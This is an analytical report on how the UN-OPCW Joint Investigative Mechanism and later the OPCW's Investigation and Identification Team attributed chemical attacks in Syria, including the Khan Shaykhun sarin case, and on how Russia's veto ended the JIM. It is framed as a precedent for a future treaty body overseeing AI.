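# How the UN and the OPCW attributed chemical attacks in Syria, and what it implies for an AI treaty body

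## The chemical weapons ban and the missing power to name violators

Two international bodies were given the job of naming those who carried out chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ran the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) from 2015 to 2017. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), a unit inside the OPCW, took up the work under a 2018 decision and was still issuing reports in 2026. Both attributed some attacks to Syrian government forces and others to the Islamic State group. Their record is a precedent for any treaty body that would name violators, including one that might someday oversee an agreement limiting how states develop or use AI.

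The Chemical Weapons Convention set up an elaborate system for checking stockpiles and establishing whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it included no procedure for determining who had used it.

### The Convention and its three organs

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical warfare but let states own the weapons, and states' reservations largely reduced it to a promise not to use them first, as Trapp explains in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Trapp, a chemist, advised the convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years on the OPCW's staff.

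That later treaty, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, has been in force since 1997. Under Article I, members must never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. They must also destroy any chemical weapons they have. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counted 193 member states in December 2025.

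Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because of it, the ban covers substances that nobody has yet synthesised, as well as ordinary industrial chemicals once someone decides to kill with them.

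Three organs run the OPCW from The Hague:

- The Conference of the States Parties is the assembly of all members, with one vote each. It seeks consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of those present and voting.
- The Executive Council has 41 members, whom the Conference elects for two-year terms. It handles compliance day to day and needs two-thirds of its whole membership, 28 votes, for a decision of substance.
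- The Technical Secretariat is the staff, under a Director-General. It includes the inspectors, and none of its members may take instructions from a government.

No state has a veto in the Conference or the Council. If a member ignores a Council request to fix a compliance problem, the Conference can suspend its rights under the treaty. The Conference can also recommend collective measures to members and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, but it cannot authorise force.

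The treaty is less clear on who decides whether a member has broken it. According to Trapp, some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. The voting rules suggest that the Council has this power. Either way, governments were to make a political decision based on facts supplied by the Secretariat.

### Three kinds of inspection

Most OPCW inspections are routine. A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It then makes yearly declarations about industrial sites that handle chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as Schedules, and inspectors visit to check these declarations. An OPCW fact sheet hosted by the American Chemical Society describes the visits as cooperative events and reports more than 5,500 of them between April 1997 and June 2014. *The Verification Regime within and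 outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) points out a weakness in this system. A chemical on no Schedule generally goes undeclared, so inspectors don't see it, even where the general purpose criterion would make it a weapon.

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any place under that state's control, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The inspectors report facts, and the Council then considers whether there was any non-compliance.

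The Convention provides for an investigation of alleged use when a member reports a chemical attack. If a member that believes it has been attacked asks for assistance, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours. Another member can start the same procedure through a challenge request. The team may enter hospitals and refugee camps, take samples from soil, munitions and patients, and question witnesses. The Convention comes closest to attribution in its rules for these investigations, which require the team's report to include any information it comes across that might help identify the origin of the weapon, such as impurities in a sample. The rules do not require inspectors to identify who used the weapon.

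No state has ever used either procedure. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use since 1997, so none requested a challenge inspection in Syria during the war before its government fell. The victim's route was poorly suited to Syria anyway, because the government entitled to request help was also the chief suspect.

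*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested such an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Trapp tentatively suggests that governments held back because they seem to have feared the political risk, and because a botched first attempt could have damaged the procedure itself. Bertha adds that expectations rise the longer the procedure goes unused, which makes a first use harder each year. These explanations are plausible but rest on inference. In September 2013 the Executive Council created an even stronger tool when it told the Secretariat to inspect any further Syrian site that a member linked to the weapons programme. The Council kept no power to halt such an inspection, although the Director-General could judge one unwarranted. No member is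 known to have invoked that right either, which gives the explanations some support.

### Ghouta and the removal of the declared stockpile

The crisis that led to that 2013 decision began on 21 August, when rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, struck opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in the area called Ghouta. Syria had not yet joined the Convention, so a UN team investigated under a separate procedure of the Secretary-General, with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. The team found that chemical weapons had been used on a relatively large scale and that the casualties included many civilians. The procedure exists to determine whether an attack took place, and the team did not name the attacker.

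After Western governments threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and on 14 September Syria deposited the papers to join the treaty. Trapp treats this as a case of "coercive compliance", in which a state accepts disarmament because of outside pressure rather than because it has weighed the long-term advantages.

On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a destruction programme, and the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it that evening in resolution 2118 (United Nations, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*, 2013). The Security Council also decided that a breach, including "any use of chemical weapons by anyone in the Syrian Arab Republic" (quoted in Rappler, 2013), would lead to measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force.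 Imposing those measures would require a further resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The council would also need to know whom to target, and in 2013 no international body had the task of identifying who was responsible.

The disarmament went quickly. An OPCW-UN Joint Mission began work on 16 October 2013 and closed on 30 September 2014, by which time ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the report sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024). But the operation could cover only what Syria declared, and Syria had hidden part of its programme.

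### Why chlorine stayed behind

Chlorine would have stayed in Syria even if the declaration had been complete. It is used to purify drinking water and, in bulk, by industry, and it is on none of the three Schedules, so a government does not have to declare or surrender the chlorine at its waterworks. Sarin, by contrast, is a Schedule 1 chemical with practically no civilian use, and an undeclared stock of it is itself a violation.

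As weapons the two differ just as much. Chlorine is a choking agent that forms hydrochloric acid in the lungs, and it kills far fewer of those it reaches. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) found that medical workers and rescuers in opposition areas had counted 188 deaths directly from chlorine, compared with more than 5,000 people treated for injuries. The gas is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from ordinary bombing. It needs no specialised plant or knowledge, and Syrian forces packed it into improvised munitions they already knew how to build, mostly variants of the barrel bombs they dropped from helicopters. Schneider and Lütkefend think the low death toll was part of the reason for using chlorine, since it made an attack less likely to make international headlines.

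Using chlorine this way is as illegal as using sarin, because under the general purpose criterion a cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to gas people with it. But that intent is hard to prove. When the Executive Council demanded in 2020 that Syria declare its remaining weapons, it had to ask for "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", and an inspector cannot tell what chlorine is intended for by examining a storage tank. The OPCW could therefore learn almost nothing from checking chlorine stocks, and evidence of a violation generally appeared only after an attack.

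### The Fact-Finding Mission

Reports of chlorine attacks in Hama province reached the OPCW in the spring of 2014, about six months after Syria joined the organisation. On 29 April the Director-General announced a Fact-Finding Mission (FFM). According to OPCW (2014), the mission was to establish the facts around allegations that toxic chemicals, reportedly chlorine, had been used for hostile purposes. The OPCW states explicitly that the FFM's mandate does not include identifying who was responsible.

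The limit came partly from how the mission was set up. The treaty's own procedures had not been used, so the Director-General relied on a general authority to uphold the Convention's aims and on Syria's consent. The Executive Council endorsed the arrangement afterwards, and members never negotiated terms of reference. According to Trapp, the mission therefore depended on what the Syrian government, and later the Russian government, would support. A government under suspicion had little reason to accept investigators who might name it, though this is inferred from the arrangement, not stated in the founding documents. The limit also matched the Convention's division of labour, in which staff supply facts and governments judge them.

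That division leaves no gap in an ordinary compliance case. If inspectors find an undeclared nerve-agent plant on a state's territory, everyone knows whose plant it is. But after a gas attack in a civil war, several armed forces may have had access to the site, and at least two of them may have had the weapon. The drafters had provided a way to establish what happened, but the dispute in Syria was over who had done it.

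The mission's experts interviewed casualties, doctors and witnesses, reviewed hospital records, examined munition remnants where that was safe, and split samples between independent laboratories. By early 2024 the mission had reported on 74 alleged incidents and found use or likely use of chemical weapons in 20 of them: 14 with chlorine, three with sarin and three with mustard agent. In many of the others the evidence was insufficient for a finding, so an attack may still have taken place. The mission had been improvised, and Trapp notes that its lack of agreed terms left it open to charges of political bias and poor procedure.

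### From an attack to a cost

Between a gas attack and any penalty for it lie four separate steps, and in the Syrian case different bodies took them.

| Step | Question | Who dealt with it for Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the attack | Did someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon at this place and time? | The FFM |
| Attribution | Who carried it out? | The JIM from 2015 to 2017, then the IIT |
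| Non-compliance finding | Has a member state broken the Convention? | The Executive Council and the Conference |
| Imposing a cost | What happens to the violator? | The Conference, the UN Security Council, or states acting alone |

Attribution is a finding of fact, not a criminal conviction or a ruling that a state broke the treaty. A separate UN body, the IIIM, gathers evidence for criminal courts. When investigators attribute an attack to the Islamic State, which is not a party to the Convention, no member state is automatically in breach. Trapp raises the harder case of a member state's citizen who uses gas while fighting in an insurgency abroad. That state may have violated the ban, failed to enforce it, or had no means of enforcing it there. A state can also fail to comply without any attack taking place, for example by filing a false declaration.

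The steps also do not have to come in order. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase on 7 April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, but the JIM did not attribute that attack to the Syrian government until October.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

Dates up to April 2018 mostly follow the chronology in Schneider and Lütkefend.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2012 | US President Barack Obama declares a "red line" on chemical weapons in Syria |
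| 23 December 2012 | First recorded chemical attack of the war, in Homs |
| 21 August 2013 | Sarin attack on Ghouta |
| 27 September 2013 | Security Council adopts resolution 2118 |
| 14 October 2013 | Syria becomes a party to the Convention |
| 29 April 2014 | OPCW announces the FFM |
| 7 August 2015 | Security Council creates the JIM |
| January 2016 | OPCW confirms the destruction of Syria's declared arsenal |
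| 4 April 2017 | Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun |
| 17 November 2017 | The JIM's mandate expires after Russian vetoes |
| 7 April 2018 | Chlorine attack on Douma; US, British and French strikes follow on 14 April |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference votes to have the Secretariat identify perpetrators, which leads to the IIT |
| 9 July 2020 | After the IIT attributes attacks of March 2017 to Syrian government forces, the Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities |
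| 21 April 2021 | Conference suspends some of Syria's rights, the first such sanction on a member, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) |
| 8 December 2024 | President Bashar al-Assad's government falls |
| October 2025 | OPCW re-establishes a continuous presence in Damascus, as told in OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) |
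| 21 January 2026 | The IIT's fifth report attributes a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita to a Syrian air force helicopter |
| 9 July 2026 | Executive Council restores Syria's rights by consensus, as Abdulghany recounts in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) |

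## How the Joint Investigative Mechanism worked and what it found

By early 2015 the FFM had concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three villages in northern Syria. On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which gave the JIM the job of finding out who had done it.

Russia and the United States had proposed the JIM together, as France's ambassador later reminded the UN Security Council. The speeches at its creation, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), already contained much of the later argument. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the JIM would help establish who was responsible and would work impartially and professionally. Samantha Power of the United States said that "pointing the finger matters" and would help prevent further attacks.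 Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, denied that the government or its army had ever used chemical weapons. He complained that earlier missions had been partial, had relied on false witness statements and had worked from outside the country.

### The mandate

Resolution 2235 required the JIM to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise taken part in chemical attacks in Syria. In principle, this covered anyone from a helicopter pilot to a head of state. The qualifier allowed the JIM to assign responsibility only as far up as its evidence could support, and its reports never named a person.

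The JIM could take up an incident only if the FFM had already found that a chemical attack had happened or likely happened. IDSA's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* points out that this excluded Ghouta, because the UN inquiry into that attack came before the FFM existed. The JIM had to give any evidence it found of other attacks to the FFM and the Secretary-General.

The resolution obliged Syria to give the JIM full access to any place, person or material that the investigators had reasonable grounds to see, including in territory the government did not control. But the JIM had no judicial powers. It could not compel anyone to hand over documents or give an interview, and it could not protect witnesses. Its mandate lasted one year, and the Security Council could extend it.

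### The panel, its sources and its standard of proof

The Secretary-General appointed a leadership panel of three: Virginia Gamba of Argentina as head, Adrian Neritani of Albania for political matters and Eberhard Schanze of Germany for the investigation. Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, became head in May 2017 and signed the final report with Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl. At full strength in 2016, the mechanism had only 22 professionals from 16 countries, including the panel, with investigators in The Hague, political staff in New York and a liaison officer in Damascus. According to the UN's *Fact Sheet OPCW* (2018), the regular UN budget paid only the salaries, and a voluntary trust fund covered material and technical needs.

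Nobody had done this work before, so the JIM wrote its own methods. It took the FFM's evidence "as is", without checking the FFM's methods or whether its sources were truthful. This saved time and avoided a quarrel between two bodies that depended on each other, but a flaw in how the FFM collected evidence could carry over into an attribution. The JIM partly compensated by gathering new material and putting the most important items through separate forensic analysis.

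According to IDSA, the FFM's reports mentioned 116 alleged incidents in 2014 and 2015, and the FFM confirmed 23 of them. (The FFM's later total of 20 is lower, probably because it groups together attacks on the same village.) The JIM chose nine of the confirmed incidents based on their severity, the type of munition and its delivery method, and how much data existed. The nine are therefore not a representative sample, so the JIM's results cannot be used to estimate each side's share of all chemical attacks.

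For these cases, the JIM reviewed more than 8,500 pages of documents, 200 interview transcripts and 450 videos, according to its *Third report* (2016). It asked 28 governments for information, and 14 supplied information about specific cases. Four forensic and defence institutes checked when and where the videos were filmed and whether they had been altered. Investigators also looked for circular reporting, in which apparently separate accounts come from one source.

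The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016) set out a scale of evidence with three levels:

- Overwhelming evidence was "highly convincing".
- Substantial evidence was "very solid".
- Sufficient evidence was credible and reliable enough for the panel to find that a party had been involved.

When the evidence was weaker than this, the panel called it insufficient and made no finding. It did not assign probabilities to the levels. In all six of its attributions, it described its evidence or information as "sufficient", the lowest level that allowed a finding, so in practice the scale worked as a single threshold. The evidence may have been stronger in some cases, but a reader cannot tell from the labels which ones the panel considered strongest.

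### The eleven cases

The JIM investigated nine cases in its first year and two more in 2017. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State, and it left five undetermined. The last column shows the time between each attack and the report that gave the JIM's final position on it.

| Place | Date of attack | Agent | Finding | Time to finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
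| Kafr Zita | 11 April 2014 | Chlorine | Undetermined | 28 months |
| Kafr Zita | 18 April 2014 | Chlorine | Undetermined | 30 months |
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 28 months |
| Al-Tamanah | 29–30 April 2014 | Chlorine (alleged) | Undetermined | 28 months |
| Al-Tamanah | 25–26 May 2014 | Chlorine (alleged) | Undetermined | 27 months |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 19 months |
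| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | 17 months |
| Binnish | 24 March 2015 | Chlorine | Undetermined | 19 months |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | 12 months |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | 13 months |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | Under 7 months |

### Chlorine and the question of who had helicopters

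The JIM could not identify the attacker from the use of chlorine alone, because every party to the war could get it. The Syrian government said that the Nusrah Front, a jihadist group on the UN's terrorism list, had seized a plant near Aleppo in 2012 that held about 400 tons of chlorine. The JIM confirmed that someone had later moved containers from the site, but it could not find out where they went.

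The delivery method was more revealing. Experts estimated from images of the remnants that the barrel bombs weighed 350 to 400 kg, too heavy for the small drones that rebels flew. The JIM found no evidence that rebels had fired the devices from improvised launchers on the ground, and concluded that barrel bombs of this design could only have been dropped from helicopters. The government confirmed that it had controlled Syrian airspace at the time, but said it could not rule out flights below its radar coverage.

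The government had also left 15 helicopters behind, nine of them in working order, when it lost the Taftanaz airbase. The main alternative the panel had to exclude was that rebels had flown these helicopters. The panel reasoned that helicopters need trained crews, maintenance and spare parts, and that Syrian air defences would very probably have detected or destroyed a rebel aircraft in the west of the country. It found no evidence of any rebel helicopter flight at the relevant times and places. It asked the government for information about such flights and received none. This absence of evidence is a fairly strong argument against a rebel flight, since the government had every reason to report a rebel helicopter if it had seen one.

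In Sarmin, a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas that killed all six members of the family inside. The damage was consistent with a heavy object falling from a great height, not with an explosion. Videos showed refrigerant canisters and a purple substance on the floor, which matched the design of other barrel bombs from that month. The government said that it had flown no missions that day but supplied no evidence for this, and other sources told the JIM that helicopters had flown at the time of the attack.

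The panel at first could not tell whether the bomb that hit Qmenas on the same day had held explosives or chlorine. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) resolved the case two months later. Two nearby witnesses described a strong odour and choking, patients had arrived at a hospital with matching symptoms, and satellite images showed a patch of unhealthy vegetation at the impact site.

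The undetermined cases help show how the panel worked. The government acknowledged an air strike on Kafr Zita on 18 April 2014 and said that a green gas had come out of a house it hit. People had moved the remnants before anyone documented them. The panel could not determine whether the bomb had contained chlorine or had struck chlorine on the ground, so it named nobody. At Binnish, investigators had a canister with traces of chlorine and a chain of custody (a record of everyone who had handled it), but they could not connect it to an impact site. For the April incident at Al-Tamanah, the panel could not confirm that a chemical attack had taken place, although the FFM had found that attackers used chlorine in that village.

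The investigators also found that someone appeared to have placed remnants from elsewhere at some alleged impact sites, and that some videos offered as evidence showed other places or ordinary explosions. Syria's complaint about unreliable opposition evidence therefore had some basis. The panel set that material aside and, where too little evidence remained, left the case open.

### The Islamic State's mustard agent

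The panel also used elimination to attribute two attacks to the Islamic State, with fewer complications. Both attacks involved sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. At Marea, attackers fired about 50 artillery shells from an area that the Islamic State held, and several of the shells were filled with mustard. The panel concluded that no other party had the ability, motive and means.

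The Syrian government itself had reported the attack on Umm Hawsh to the OPCW. A mortar shell hit a house, and its owner and a neighbour spent about four hours cleaning up an oily liquid. Both women suffered severe blistering and still had health problems when the JIM interviewed them a year later. A second shell of the same homemade type stuck in a pavement, and its angle showed that it had come from the east or south-east. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led alliance, held the village. The Islamic State held positions 600 to 800 metres to the east, within the 1 to 2 km range of such mortars, while the closest government troops appear to have been 8.7 km away. Impurities in the mustard suggested a fairly simple production route that the Islamic State was known to be able to use.

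### How far up the chain the JIM could go

The fourth report came closest to naming the people behind an attack. The JIM traced the flights over Talmenes to Hama airbase and those over Qmenas and Sarmin to Humaymim airbase, and identified three helicopter squadrons stationed at the two bases. It could not confirm who had commanded the squadrons. It had asked to meet the base commanders of the time, but the government instead provided two generals, who gave broad answers about procedure. The government also refused to describe its command structure, citing national security.

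The JIM had particular trouble obtaining flight records. Syrian officials had told it that no flight plans for the missions existed, because helicopter crews flew on short notice and reported back only verbally. In October 2016, the government sent the Security Council its comments on the third report (Syrian Government, *Letter dated 10 October 2016 from the Permanent Representative*, 2016). The JIM noticed that these comments mentioned an internal Syrian investigation that had reviewed flight plans for both airbases, and it asked again for the records. A year later, Syria had still not provided the results of that investigation.

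The panel said that whoever had effective control of the squadrons must be held accountable, but that connecting the units to individuals would take other investigative skills and ways of collecting information. The lack of that connection matters a great deal for a criminal prosecution but little for a state's responsibility under the Convention, since a government is responsible for what its air force does.

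### Khan Shaykhun: the crater

On the morning of 4 April 2017, about 100 people died in Khan Shaykhun, a town of some 16,000 in Idlib province controlled by Islamist armed groups. At least 200 others survived acute poisoning. The FFM's report, OPCW (2017), appeared on 29 June and concluded that the victims had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. It identified the likely source as a crater in a road in the north of the town.

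The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) followed on 26 October. Investigators had started with eight scenarios, including those that governments had proposed. They seriously considered three: a chemical bomb dropped from an aircraft, an air strike on a store of chemicals, and an explosive charge set off on the ground. The last is a version of the staging hypothesis, the claim that an attack was faked or arranged to blame the Syrian government.

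The JIM found no evidence of a chemical store. One alleged depot appeared to be a medical post that had treated victims, and samples that the Syrian government took from another suspected building contained no trace of sarin. UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* reports that the material for Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh together included 2,247 photographs, 1,284 video files, 120 audio files, 639 documents and interviews with more than 30 witnesses. Seventeen of those witnesses spoke about Khan Shaykhun, in addition to the people the FFM had already questioned.

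Satellite images from 3 April did not show the crater. A witness photographed and filmed it between 08:04 and 09:17 the next morning, and a forensic institute verified those times. It was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep, with a bent piece of metal sticking out of it and a round object that looked like the filler cap of a chemical munition.

Syria gave the JIM a technical report arguing that somebody had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kg of explosive. The report cited the lack of tail fins or a rocket motor and said that somebody had planted three pieces of metal as evidence. It also took the sarin still present ten days later as a sign that the charge had been badly calculated.

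The JIM put the question to three institutes and two individual explosives experts. They said that 10 kg of TNT would have done far more damage to the surroundings. A metal cabinet 3 to 5 metres from the crater had no significant holes, and the road surface had few cracks and no raised rim. The metal was also too large and too deeply buried to be consistent with a charge on the surface. One expert found that the edges of the crater had no marks from digging tools. The evidence best fitted a heavy, thin-walled bomb filled with liquid and carrying only a small explosive charge. One expert estimated its mass at 300 to 450 kg and thought it had fallen from between 4,000 and 10,000 metres.

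The experts did not entirely rule out other causes, but the physical evidence clearly supports a bomb more strongly than a ground charge. The photographs it relies on were taken in the first hours after the attack.

The argument about the amount of sarin is weaker. The JIM calculated that a bomb releasing 150 to 250 litres would leave 10 to 15 per cent on the ground, and that this would be more sarin than a 25-litre ground device would leave. But at the low end, 10 per cent of 150 litres is only 15 litres. That is more than the ground device would leave only if less than 60 per cent of the device's contents stayed on the road, and the report doesn't estimate that percentage.

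### Khan Shaykhun: the sarin

The chemistry is the most original part of the investigation. Binary sarin comes from mixing isopropanol, a common alcohol, with methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), a far more specialised chemical. Making DF leaves impurities, some of which carry over into the sarin. Investigators can use these to work out how the DF was made and, with luck, where it came from.

In 2014 the OPCW took samples of Syria's DF before the rest was destroyed. The JIM commissioned a laboratory to compare five of them with samples from Khan Shaykhun. All contained the impurity phosphorus hexafluoride, or PF6. Experiments showed that PF6 forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is hard to handle, but not when the manufacturer uses another common ingredient. Long storage does not produce PF6, and distillation does not remove it. Two of the five Syrian samples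 also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with that impurity, two further groups of chemicals appeared, and both were also in the Khan Shaykhun samples.

The JIM concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria's stockpile and that the way it was made suggested a chemical plant. Mulet told the Security Council that the mixture would be very difficult to copy even for someone who knew its exact composition. This makes it very unlikely that a rebel group made the DF itself, but does not exclude theft of the government's DF. The JIM stated in its report that the finding concerns the origin of the DF, not who released the sarin. It also described the markers only as "believed to be unique". Its report covers tests of different production methods but no comparison with DF from other countries' programmes.

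### Khan Shaykhun: the aircraft

France and the United States had publicly stated that a Syrian Su-22, a Soviet-designed fighter-bomber, took off from Sha'irat airbase, flew over Khan Shaykhun at 06:37 and 06:46, and carried out up to six strikes. Two witnesses had filmed smoke rising from four places in the town between 06:42 and 06:52, and both videos include the sound of an aircraft. The videos are good evidence of an air raid on the town at the right time, but they do not show the chemical bomb, because none of the four plumes came from the crater.

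Syria let the JIM see logbooks from Sha'irat. Two entries recorded flights at the relevant time, both as conventional attacks on places about 8 and 18 km from the town. The JIM interviewed one of the pilots, who reported flying no closer to the town than 7 to 9 km and carrying three 500 kg conventional bombs. Syria said the other pilot had later been shot down and was missing in action. Another map the JIM had seen showed an aircraft about 5 km from the town.

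A weapons expert told the JIM that a plane could hit Khan Shaykhun from these distances, depending on its height, speed and flight path. This is plausible, because a bomb released in level flight at 4,000 metres and 900 km/h would, without air resistance, fall for about 29 seconds and travel about 7 km forward. But it would travel in the direction the plane was heading, and the report does not reconstruct that heading for any bomb release.

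The JIM acknowledged that it had found no specific information confirming whether a Su-22 from Sha'irat had attacked Khan Shaykhun, and Mulet said that it could not establish with certainty the type of plane or where it had taken off. But the government's account was inconsistent. Within ten days of the attack, it had twice stated publicly that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday. Its air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

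The panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. That judgement depends on the combined evidence, because no single part of it identifies the attacker. A rebel group might in theory have obtained Syrian DF, but it would still have needed an aircraft to drop the bomb. The flight data alone would not have supported the finding, but together with the crater and the chemistry, they make the government's responsibility much more likely than any alternative the JIM examined.

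### The objections to the method

According to the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, Russia pressed for changes to the JIM's methods and for site visits. She told the Security Council that most members did not share these concerns. The JIM had visited neither Khan Shaykhun nor Umm Hawsh. The FFM had not gone to Khan Shaykhun either, and a letter to the Council gave its reasons (Security Council Report, *S/2017/905*, 2017).

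The JIM answered that the Nusrah Front controlled Khan Shaykhun and that fighting made a visit dangerous for its staff and for people who had cooperated with them. By the autumn of 2017, somebody had also filled the crater with concrete, and there was little left to examine. This is a good answer for that autumn but a less satisfying one for the investigation as a whole, because inspectors who reached the crater in the first days could have taken their own samples and looked for the missing tail fins. The objection is a fair criticism of how slowly international investigators could get to the scene, but it does little to undermine the analysis of the photographs.

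The decision not to take samples at Sha'irat is harder to defend. A JIM team spent three days at the airbase in October checking logbooks and photographing munitions and the fittings that hold them on the aircraft, but collecting samples was not among its objectives. The JIM explained that the base covered about 10 square kilometres and that there was little chance of finding a trace of a single chemical bomb without knowing where to look. Although a negative result would have proved almost nothing, a positive one would have been extremely valuable, and the team was already there with three OPCW technical experts.

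The chain of custody was also incomplete. Unidentified people had removed the metal fragments from the crater, and the JIM accepted that this reduced their value as evidence. This seriously weakens the evidence from the filler cap, which the JIM called "uniquely consistent" with Syrian chemical bombs based on information whose source it did not disclose. It matters much less for the sarin. According to Mulet, the same markers appeared in samples the FFM received from the Syrian government and in samples from non-governmental organisations. Opposition activists could not have planted those markers in the government's samples without access to sarin of the right composition, and the government had no reason to add them.

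The medical records are another problem, as the JIM itself reported. Of 247 patient records, 57 gave admission times that the JIM counted as earlier than the attack. Ten patients appeared to have reached a hospital 125 km away by 07:00. One person's blood tested negative for sarin but their urine tested positive, which medical experts called impossible and the JIM attributed to contamination during sampling. Rescuers had also used a gas monitor not known to detect sarin, and some treatment looked wrong for nerve-agent poisoning.

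The panel thought that poor training, chaos or attempts to exaggerate the event for the media might explain these oddities. Bad record-keeping is plausible during a mass poisoning, but the JIM stated that it had not investigated the admission times and could not say whether they were connected to staging. Nearly a quarter of the records it received had this problem, and checking how those hospitals recorded times would have been an obvious step. The failure to check is probably the most justified criticism of the report, although wrong admission times do not explain the bomb crater or the composition of the sarin.

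Outsiders also had to take some of the evidence on trust, because the JIM classified witness statements, information from governments and reports from forensic institutes as confidential. Witnesses needed that protection, and governments would probably have shared less without it, but it meant critics could not check, for example, who had produced the map showing an aircraft 5 km from the town.

Ja'afari's charge of partiality is less convincing. Syria hosted three JIM visits in 2017, and the panel reported that during the first, the government had engaged constructively and supplied all the materials the panel requested. The report that blamed Damascus for the Khan Shaykhun attack also blamed the Islamic State for an attack that Damascus had reported.

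### What the investigators found difficult

In its last report, the panel asked for a thorough review of the lessons from its work. The UN's disarmament office carried out the review with funding from Canada and Switzerland, and published it as guidance for future investigations (UNODA, 2020). The office recommends how to set up a credible body for identifying perpetrators, but insists that any such body must be free to decide for itself on the matters these recommendations cover.

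The panels acknowledged several problems in their reports to the Security Council. Investigators often worked on attacks more than two years old. Much of the material had reached them second or third hand, and independent witnesses were hard to find because so much information came from the same rescuers, medical staff and monitoring groups. The first panel regretted that some countries in the region had not contributed more. Mulet's panel called for a lasting capacity to investigate new attacks quickly.

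Some of the delay came from the way the Security Council had set up the JIM. Nearly seven months passed between resolution 2235 and the start of the case investigations on 1 March 2016, because the JIM first had to recruit staff, find secure offices and negotiate access to the FFM's files. It closed its office in The Hague that September, as its mandate neared its end. The Security Council renewed the mandate on 17 November 2016, but Mulet did not take over until May 2017, and work on Umm Hawsh began on 25 May. Haley estimated that the JIM lost nearly six months because of the late renewal. The attack on Khan Shaykhun took place during that period, when the JIM had a valid mandate but no new head. The JIM reported on the attack on 26 October, three weeks before its mandate expired because of Russian vetoes.

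## How Russia's veto ended the mechanism and a majority vote replaced it

The JIM's mandate ran for a year at a time, and each renewal needed nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia is a permanent member, and from September 2015 its air force fought alongside the government that the JIM was investigating. Russia could close the JIM by vetoing its next extension, without persuading anyone that the findings were wrong.

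The expiry date made the veto much more powerful. If the council had created a body with no expiry date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed that resolution. But Russia might well have refused such a body in 2015, and then there would have been no JIM.

### The warning in 2016

The JIM first blamed the Syrian government in August 2016, and its mandate was due to run out on 31 October. On 28 October the United States circulated a draft renewing it for a year, under a procedure that treats a text as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. Russia objected almost immediately, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2016), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the council. Russia had apparently told some members privately that it would veto a straightforward renewal.

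Russia wanted the JIM to monitor and investigate the use of chemical weapons by armed groups across the region. It had circulated a similar proposal that April. Angola, China and Venezuela seemed to support the regional focus, but Russia was apparently alone in arguing that the JIM had not substantiated its conclusions. The United States replied that investigating several countries would take time and money away from unfinished work in Syria.

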